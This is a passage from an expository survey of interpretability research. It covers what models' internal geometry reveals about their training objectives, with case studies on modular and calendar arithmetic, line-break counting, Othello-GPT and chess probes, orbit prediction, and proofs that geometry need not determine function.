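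The calculation has two weaknesses. It assumes logits so small that the right answer would get a probability of about 2% on the circle and 3% with the even spread, whereas trained networks are almost certain of their answers. It also doesn't involve addition, so on its own it would favour a circle for 97 kinds of flower too.

Addition enters in a separate part of the theory. Tan and colleagues argue that the output weights settle into a plane first, so the training signal that reaches the embeddings also lies in a single plane, and weight decay removes whatever lies outside it. Within that plane, the embeddings of two numbers have to combine into a point near the right answer, which forces the embeddings into evenly spaced positions around a circle. This argument covers only one circle, while the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five, which take up ten dimensions. That is still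 far fewer than the 112 dimensions that neural collapse would need.

The networks in both cases can have the same loss. Modular addition differs in how the classes relate to each other, because adding 1 to an input always moves the answer to the next class. A circle instead of an even spread is therefore a clue to the prediction target and the pressure towards fewer dimensions, but not to the loss.

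### Six months after August

Since language models also arrange months in a circle, a model asked for the month six months after August could go halfway round the circle. Engels and colleagues ran interventions that seemed to support this. When they moved the starting day or month to another position on its circle, the answer changed accordingly. They also tried positions all over the plane, inside and outside the circle, and Mistral 7B's answers for weekdays depended mainly on the angle. At layer 8, the intervention worked nearly as well when they fitted the circle within the plane their sparse autoencoder had found as when they fitted it within the main components of the activations for these questions.

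Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to work out which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. It uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums.

To find where the model does the addition, the researchers searched each layer for a small set of directions that hold one quantity, such as the starting month. They tested whether patching those directions from one prompt into another changed the answer as expected. At the last token of the prompt, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately, with over 95% success, until just before the MLP at layer 18. After that MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, while swapping the answer worked nearly every time. So the model combines the two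 inputs in this MLP.

There is no circle of months at that point. Feucht and colleagues found one at the token for the starting month, but a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

The strongest evidence comes from swapping activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the total from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output February. Swaps like this worked about as often as the model gets month questions right without a swap. In the reverse swap, they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to output 14, sometimes 114, but never a month. More than 60% of these reverse swaps gave the expected total, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The researchers found the directions used for the swaps by searching within each task,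 without training them to work across tasks.

The swaps also show that when the model gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, it has often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. When the researchers copied its result from these questions into a sum, it gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time.

The model represents the total as Fourier features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 14, the wave with period 2 encodes that the number is even, and the wave with period 5 encodes that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had described the number code that language models use for ordinary addition as a helix, because a number's position circles on the waves while also moving steadily in one direction as the number grows. The periods follow the decimal system people use to write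 numbers, and they don't include 12.

Twenty-eight neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total, do most of the adding. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The neurons form one group per period, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow pointing at the total on that period's circle. Each neuron in this type of MLP multiplies two weighted sums. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a sum that depends on the starting point by one that depends on the number of steps, and the clock method needs such products. The model therefore seems to add on circles, though these represent digits rather than months.

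Experiments that change the waves directly give less convincing evidence. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes to the waves in ordinary sums, then used them to set a different total in calendar questions. For example, changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer to "four months after March" from July to June. The answers moved towards the new totals, but only when the researchers made the waves ten times their usual size. They suggest that later layers may also rely on other information. An activation that far from normal could also have side effects.

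The two studies are consistent because they intervened at different places. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month at its own token, which stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the information to the last token. The addition happens just after that. Changing August to October before the addition changes the total, however the model adds. The circle represents the input, another code represents the total, and the circle for the answer appears near the end. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore steered along the smooth curve of weekdays, at layer 28, after the calculation was over.

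This reconciliation is still partly an inference, because Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues studied the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues don't claim that other models add in the same way, and they didn't work out how Llama-3.1-8B turns 14 into February. They also tested only questions that count forwards, so the model might use the circle more directly for a question such as how many months there are between July and September.

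### Counting characters to the end of a line

Some models do calculate with the shape itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. In one example, each line holds about 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" wouldn't, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum".

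The model's average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters follow a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe could still predict the number of characters so far with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the count along a straight line. When the researchers deleted those six dimensions at an early layer, predictions got much worse where a line break came next but changed little elsewhere. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

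The curve matters because of how the model compares the current count with the line width, which lies on a curve of its own. An attention head rotates one curve relative to the other. To see why this helps, imagine that both are simple circles, with the current count $i$ at the angle $\theta i$ and the width $k$ at the angle $\theta k$. If the head turns the first by an extra angle $\theta\epsilon$, the match between the two is

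$$\cos(\theta(k-i-\epsilon))$$

which is greatest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. It is the same trigonometry as in modular addition, used here to subtract. A straight number line wouldn't allow this, because multiplying two positions on a line gives a result that just keeps growing with both of them.

The head's weights show this rotation. Before the head acts, the direction for a character count and the direction for a line width of the same value have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside the head, the best-matching directions have a similarity of nearly 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A single head would not distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

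Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues placed such a boundary using only average activations. On real text, it scored a place with a line break higher than a place without one 91% of the time.

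Replacing one average with another shows that the model uses the count, but this test would work for a code of any shape. The evidence for the curve comes from the attention heads, whose weights align the two curves at the offset the explanation requires. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without a map of the model's features, and made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. So even with the right methods, it helps to know what the model is tracking before testing how it calculates.

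### Which interventions can identify an algorithm?

An intervention can distinguish between algorithms only if it acts at the token and layer where the model combines its inputs. Every algorithm for adding months starts by reading the month, so changing the input can't show which one the model uses.

The intervention also needs a case where the candidate algorithms predict different results. If they predict the same result, it can confirm that the model uses the information, but not how. If Llama added months by moving around a circle of twelve, totals of 3 and 15 would both land on March, and copying either into an ordinary sum should have the same effect. Copying them produced different numbers, in line with base-ten addition. Opposite pairs of numbers can distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because only the pizza should fail on them.

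Researchers who delete components should also run the reverse test, keeping those components and deleting everything else. If the model fails without the components, it needs them, but they could still be a small part of the mechanism. The 28 neurons in Llama passed both tests on ordinary sums. Most of the remaining loss in accuracy was on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that Feucht and colleagues left out some neurons with long periods.

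To show that the shape matters, researchers also need to test both changes to the activation that should alter the answer and changes that the proposed algorithm would ignore, keeping both close to the model's normal range. If an algorithm reads only the angle, a modest change in the distance from the centre should not affect the answer. The experiments by Engels and colleagues come close to this for weekdays, but they concern how the model reads its input. For Llama's addition, researchers would need to rotate the waves at layer 18 without enlarging them, and nobody has yet shown that this is enough to change the month.

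## What do models trained on game moves and orbits keep track of?

A large language model answers so many kinds of question that researchers can rarely tell which ones shaped a given arrangement of its activations. In a board game, they know the exact state of the board at every turn and can list what a model has to work out to predict the next move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on the game of Othello in *Emergent World Representations*, and it has become a standard test case.

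In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 dimensions, trained only to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start out occupied). It is given neither the board nor the rules, and its embeddings start out random, so it starts with no information that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible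 first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

### Mine and yours

To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues probed each layer for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Small nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the model represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

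Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the labels caused the problem. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" (discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's discs). With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern when they trained a model of the same design. The table combines their linear probe results with the nonlinear probe results from Li and colleagues, which come from a separate test.

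| Layer | Black or white, linear probe | Black or white, nonlinear probe | Mine or yours, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

The first column is roughly what a probe would score by identifying every empty square and picking each disc's colour at random. Over a whole game, about 53% of squares are empty, and getting half of the rest right brings the total to 76.5%.

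The labels matter because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Suppose the squares along a row are empty, white, white, black. Black can play on the empty square. If we swap the colours, White can play there instead. With the labels "mine" and "yours", both rows become empty, yours, yours, mine. A model that stored colours would need two versions of every such pattern instead of one.

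It is also easy to see why the linear probe fails on colours. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then the disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

$$c = t\,m$$

A weighted sum can't multiply two numbers, so a linear probe can't recover the colour even if the model stores both $m$ and $t$ perfectly. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product, which is why it worked for Li and colleagues. Someone who tried only a linear probe for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the model barely tracks the discs.

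The model also appears to build its representation of the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves.

To test whether the model uses this code, they added a probe's direction to the activations at every layer, for example to turn one disc from "yours" into "mine". They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Li and colleagues had earlier got similar results with a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game can reach.

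This is the clearest case so far of a model's coordinates depending on what it is trained to predict. The model represents the discs by what matters for the next legal move, rather than by whether they are black or white. A stricter test would keep the board and change the rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) makes this possible by defining each game by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for what a move does to the board, so researchers can change any one of these and hold the others fixed.

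### Which layers use the board?

Much of the 90.8% accuracy at layer 1 may come from recording who placed which disc, without tracking the flips, so the score alone doesn't show that the model has nearly finished working out the board by then. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe's score with a floor, the best score that simple inputs allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows.

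A high probe score also doesn't mean that the model still uses the board at that layer. Hazineh and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time and found that changing the model's representation of the board affected its predicted moves mainly in the middle layers. Changes in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were near their most accurate there. Presumably, the model has already used the board information by then. They also trained one-layer models, which predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from these models too, but changing the board representation didn't change their predicted moves as expected.

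Late in the game, even the full model doesn't always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the legal moves were correct. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Few empty squares are left by then, and most of them are legal moves, so the model may be able to rely on shortcuts. Yet interventions on the board still worked in late positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore seems to have more than one way of finding the legal moves.

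To find out which squares matter for a given prediction, Li and colleagues also changed the model's representation of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. The researchers suggest that an experienced Othello player could guess the model's goal from a map of these squares without knowing how the model was trained.

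Many other squares also mattered for a second model, trained on about 112,000 games by human players, as they would for a player choosing good moves. Both models were trained with the same loss, so the difference would have to come from the data and what it made the model predict. This is a simple form of the inverse inference, but the evidence is a few example boards. The second model also saw far fewer games, and the probes used for its interventions were less accurate, getting about 9 to 13% of squares wrong. Less precise interventions could make a map look more spread out for reasons unrelated to strategy.

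### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

Knowing that a model represents the board doesn't tell us how it computes which discs have flipped. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that OthelloGPT combines many local rules of thumb instead of following one compact procedure. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably "theirs". This is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake.

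Lin and colleagues found something similar in how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that each make some move legal. The researchers identified 610 neurons that each fire almost exactly when the board contains at least one of a small group of arrangements that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover about three-quarters of all the arrangements.

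The neurons in the last layer instead suppress legal moves. Switching one off raised the probability of the move it suppresses by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the training games were random, so every legal move was equally likely and the model has to even out its probabilities. If so, these neurons reflect the prediction target, since a model trained on expert games would not need to give all legal moves the same probability.

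Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond to a particular arrangement of discs. On squares away from the centre, this lowered the probability of the move by 0.062 on average when that arrangement made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different one did. The neurons therefore do part of what the trees describe, but the effect is small, so other parts of the model contribute too.

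Readers who replied to the post by Lin and colleagues questioned the contrast between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics. The obvious algorithm for working out the board replays the game one move at a time, which takes up to 60 steps, but the model has only eight layers. It can't use its finished board from one move to compute the next, because a layer can't use later layers' results for earlier moves. One reader added that even an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like unrelated local checks if all its checks ran at once. The objection seems right, because if a short description could generate all the model's local rules, calling them an algorithm would be just as fair as calling them a bag of heuristics.

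The probes have become more structured as well. An ordinary linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square $s$ one vector $r_s$ and each state $c$ (mine, yours or empty) one vector $f_c$. The probe turns an activation into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination by

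$$\mathrm{score}(s,c) = r_s^\top B f_c$$

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with just over half as many parameters, and interventions based on it changed the predicted moves as expected.

The vectors for the squares partly reproduce the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Some of this comes from the positions that arise in real games, because the figure was still 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, but 3% when the boards were random too. They claim only that the model's linear directions fit a description that separates squares from colours in this way, not that the model itself separates them.

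Othello-GPT's activations also change differently once a move breaks the rules, although the model never saw an illegal move in training. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how far the activation at layer 5 moves from one turn to the next. From an illegal move onwards, these steps tend to be shorter than usual. A score based on step length ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The signal is fairly weak, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether it affects what the model does.

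### Guessing a chess player's rating

In random games, a model can predict only which moves are legal. Human games contain more information, because a strong player and a beginner often choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The larger model, with 16 layers, plays legal moves 99.8% of the time and wins 64% of its games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish.

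Linear probes could read the contents of 99.6% of squares from this model, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Karvonen then probed for the skill of the player with the white pieces, measured by Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. Using activations from turns 25 to 35, a probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a random network reached 69.3%, so the game text alone contains a good deal of information about skill, but training makes that information much easier to read.

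Karvonen also tested whether the model uses this information. He computed a direction for skill by subtracting the average activation in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games, and took a similar direction from the probe. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a skill direction to the model's activations raised its win rate against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In normal games, adding it raised the rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. Adding skill probably helps more after random moves because those moves look like weak play, which leads the model to predict more bad moves.

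Unlike a map of the board, an estimate of the players' skill is a clue to what the model was trained to predict. Any model that plays chess well has to track where the pieces are, but only one that predicts people's moves needs to estimate how good they are, since the best move in a position doesn't depend on who is playing. The readable rating isn't conclusive on its own, because a model trained to win against a mixture of opponents might also learn to recognise weak ones. The games with random openings are stronger evidence, because a model trained to win would have no reason to play worse after a bad opening.

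### Same board, same answer?

A model that has learned the board should also use it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the *inductive bias probe*. The test is to fine-tune a model on a small new task and see how it generalises. Despite the name, this doesn't involve reading activations.

For Othello, the researchers assigned each board a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. They fine-tuned the model on 100 move sequences with these labels, then had it label other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original model each time. There is no correct answer for a board that the model didn't see during fine-tuning, so they scored consistency instead of accuracy. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label that the model gives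 it after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

R-IB is high if sequences that lead to the same state get the same answer. D-IB is high if sequences that lead to different states often get different answers. A model needs to score high on both, since one that gave every sequence the same answer would do perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

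They also used a much simpler world, which they call a lattice. It is a line of five positions on which an agent can step left, step right or stay put. Stepping off either end is illegal. They tested transformers, two older recurrent designs (RNN and LSTM) and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2).

| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
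| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

All the pretrained networks predict legal moves more than 99% of the time, but none comes close to 1 on both Othello scores. For the transformer, learning Othello left the first score unchanged and lowered the second. The scores come from a narrow set of positions, since the sequences were all taken from ten-move openings that lead to a single board. They also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose to 0.853 and its R-IB fell to 0.578.

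Vafa and colleagues then asked which boards the models confuse. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and a model trained to predict the next move might treat them as alike. They calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on the others, so it was more likely to treat boards as alike when their legal moves were the same. All five networks showed this gap, and it also appeared on the lattice, where the three middle positions allow the same steps.

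In a related experiment, they fine-tuned a Mamba model to write out the whole board. It made mistakes, but the board it produced often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had recovered as much of the board as it needed for its original task.

### Orbits without gravity

The same team ran a larger experiment on planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets at regular intervals and having it predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

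$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to describe its predictions. Five random samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. A simple method that compared each case with the most similar known ones, using the true masses, positions and velocities, led to the correct law all five times.

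The result shows that the model didn't generalise by Newton's law, but not that it contains five wrong laws. Vafa and colleagues describe the model as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample, but all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned model. If its predictions don't follow any simple law, a search for a short formula will return something different each time.

Part of the force is also nearly impossible to learn from orbits, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path. The researchers made up for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

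The failure is less surprising given that the model's task was to predict positions, which Kepler could do with ellipses before anyone had a law of gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that small changes in the set-up determine whether a transformer learns ellipses or forces. A transformer with a long context fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions, but one given only the most recent positions can't fit the whole curve and learns to represent forces instead. Both versions predict where the planet goes next, so the prediction task alone doesn't determine what the model keeps track of.

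Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the original model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a randomly initialized embedding, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. A linear probe could recover a bin's position from its trained embedding with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't learn a law that depends on distance without a good map of space. Later layers might still work out distances more accurately than the embeddings suggest, but the poor map plausibly explains at least some of the failure.

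### Reading a model and retraining it

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that transformers track the hidden state of whatever generates their data. Linear probes can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT, and in the belief-state experiments, small transformers kept histories apart even when those histories led to the same next-token forecast. Vafa and colleagues, however, found models that tend to merge such cases.

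A linear probe looks in the model's existing activations for directions that encode the board, while the inductive bias probe changes the model's weights and measures which similarities the model relies on when it generalises. A model can encode the board accurately along some directions while other features, such as the latest move or the set of legal moves, have more influence on what it learns next. To score well on the inductive bias probe, a model has to treat two move sequences that lead to the same board as nearly the same input, which is a stronger requirement than encoding the board somewhere in its activations.

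Vafa and colleagues' own data support this reading. They also fine-tuned the Othello models on simple questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. So the model had learned something about the board that it could use for a new task, even though it didn't generalise from random labels as a perfect model of the board would.

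The researchers found something similar in a small test of three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying that they were forces, and had it predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so failing this kind of test shows only that a model didn't apply the law, not that it lacks it.

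The merging is also only partial. A D-IB of 0.458 is well above zero, so the transformer still often gives different answers for boards with the same legal moves. The choice of layer could explain some of the remaining difference. In the belief-state experiments, the last layer had lost many of the distinctions that predicting the next token didn't require. If fine-tuning builds mainly on the last layers, it would start from activations in which similar cases are already close together. Running both tests on the same network would show whether this is the reason.

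The model's mistakes may reveal more about what it is optimizing than its accurate representation of the board does. A model trained to win at Othello would need to track the board just as much as one trained to predict legal moves, but it would be unlikely to confuse a winning position with a losing one because they allow the same moves. The confusion is therefore more specific evidence of the prediction target than the board is. However, Vafa and colleagues could detect it only because they already suspected that legal moves were what mattered. Their method tests a way of grouping states that researchers must first propose.

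## Can different objectives leave the same geometry, or the same behaviour different geometries?

Different objectives can lead to the same geometry, as they did with the circle of months. Inferring the objective from the geometry is also difficult if networks that do the same thing can have different geometries, because a difference between two of them may then mean nothing. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete pointed out that several losses can share a best solution, and that a single loss can have more than one best solution.

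### Stretching the hidden layer

Word2vec's context vectors can make up for a stretch in its word vectors, and the layers of a network can compensate for each other in the same way. Take a network with two layers and no activation function. The first layer's weights $W_1$ turn an input $x$ into a hidden activation $h = W_1x$, and the second layer's weights $W_2$ turn $h$ into the output. Choose any invertible matrix $Q$, insert it after the first layer, and insert its inverse before the second:

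$$W_2W_1x = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

The output is the same for every input, but the hidden activation is now $Qh$.

Suppose the network reports a city's longitude and latitude, and each layer copies what it receives. Four cities at the corners of a square, at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, also form a square in the hidden layer. Now let $Q$ multiply longitude by 10 and leave latitude alone. The square becomes a rectangle 20 units wide and 2 units high. Longitude's share of the variation in the hidden layer rises from half to 100/101, or 99%. The CKA between the two versions is only 0.71. A plot of the principal components would suggest that the network's task is mostly about longitude, although its answers haven't changed. A linear probe would read both coordinates perfectly from either version.

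Getting two functions from the same geometry is even easier. Changing only the second layer, so that the network outputs the sum of the two coordinates instead, changes the function but leaves the first layer's geometry as it was.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible error on its training data. They proved that two networks can compute the same function with different geometries, or different functions with the same geometry. Matrices like $Q$ account for only part of the freedom in choosing the weights. Inputs often vary in ways that don't affect the answer, and the first layer can pass this variation on as long as the second layer cancels it. For a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy of categories, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve the task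 perfectly while the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues also took a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gives to any training image. Testing on new data wouldn't necessarily identify such networks, since they also proved that, for linear networks, the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include ones with arbitrary geometries.

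Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a geometry shaped like an elephant. The proofs establish which solutions exist but don't predict which ones a network will reach, and the digit network's geometry reflected its task until the researchers rearranged it. The result therefore means that geometry isn't guaranteed to reveal what a network is optimizing, but it could still be a good clue in practice if training reliably favours some solutions over others.

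### What the function does fix

An arbitrary $Q$ no longer preserves the network's function once there is an activation function between the layers, but other changes do. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of these changes consists of adding, duplicating and rescaling hidden features. With ReLU, for example, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the output unchanged. So does adding a neuron whose output weights are zero, or a group of neurons whose outputs cancel.

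Some features survive all these changes. The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, and every fold has to come from at least one neuron that switches on or off there. Theiss and colleagues call the features behind these folds *essential* and any others *auxiliary*. The table of similarities between inputs is then the sum of two parts,

$$H^\top H = \sum_{\ell} \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top + \sum_{k} \gamma_k\, u_k u_k^\top$$

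where $H$ holds the hidden activations, each $f_\ell$ lists the values of an essential feature on all the inputs, and each $u_k$ does the same for an auxiliary feature. The function determines which folds have to be represented, though not which side of a fold a neuron is active on. It doesn't determine the weights $\gamma$, which can be any positive numbers, or the auxiliary features.

The wider a network is, the more its geometry can vary without changing its function. If the inputs have enough dimensions, as images do, the similarity table of a wide enough ReLU network can correlate with any other table as close to 1 or −1 as we like, whatever function the network computes. For twelve inputs, 65 neurons more than the minimum are enough. The network still contains the essential features, but identifying them requires looking at the output weights as well as the similarity table.

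These constructions are artificial, but Theiss and colleagues also give an example from ordinary training. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting weights produced six different networks in two families, whose similarity tables were nearly uncorrelated. All six networks solve XOR, but the two families give different outputs on inputs outside the four in the task. The training objective therefore did not determine which function the networks learned or what geometry they had.

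### How weight decay and noise narrow the choice

Training usually includes pressures besides the loss, and these can remove much of the freedom in the geometry. In the longitude example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the original network and to about 102 in the stretched one ($10^2 + 1^2 + 0.1^2 + 1^2$). Weight decay penalises this sum, so it would undo the stretch. Braun and colleagues proved that minimising the sum of squared weights leaves a single geometry, apart from rotations and reflections, and that this geometry depends only on the training data. The geometry also reflects the task, so if the output had to be four times as sensitive to longitude as to latitude, the first layer would double longitude and the second would double it again.

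Noise in the weights has a similar effect. Suppose the second layer's weight for longitude is off by 0.01. In the original network, a city at longitude 1 has a hidden value of 1, so the output is off by 0.01. In the stretched network, the hidden value is 10, so the output is off by 0.1. Networks that have to tolerate such errors therefore also end up with a single geometry. Noise in the inputs doesn't do this, because it passes through both layers and only their combined effect matters.

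However, weight decay and tolerance of noisy weights don't generally favour the same geometry. They do if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is rare in real data. Two networks could therefore compute the same function, one with small weights and the other with a high tolerance of noisy weights, and have different similarity tables.

For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues found that minimising the squared weights removes the auxiliary features and gives each essential feature a weight that matches its contribution to the output. Under certain conditions, which all six XOR networks meet, this leaves a single geometry for each function. The two families compute different functions, so weight decay doesn't make their geometries alike.

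Theiss and colleagues also question whether more tasks are enough to make networks converge. Extra tasks may rule out some solutions, but larger networks allow more of them, and developers tend to increase the number of tasks and network size together. If they are right, the convergence that Park found with several tasks depends on which solutions training favours as well as on the tasks.

### Easy features take up more room

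Even ordinary training can produce a geometry that misrepresents what a network does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of binary inputs. The easy question could be answered with a weighted sum of the inputs, while the answer to the hard one depended on them in a highly nonlinear way. The network learned to answer both perfectly, including on inputs it hadn't seen. In its last hidden layer, the answer to the easy question explained more than 50% of the variation, and the answer to the hard question explained only about 5%.

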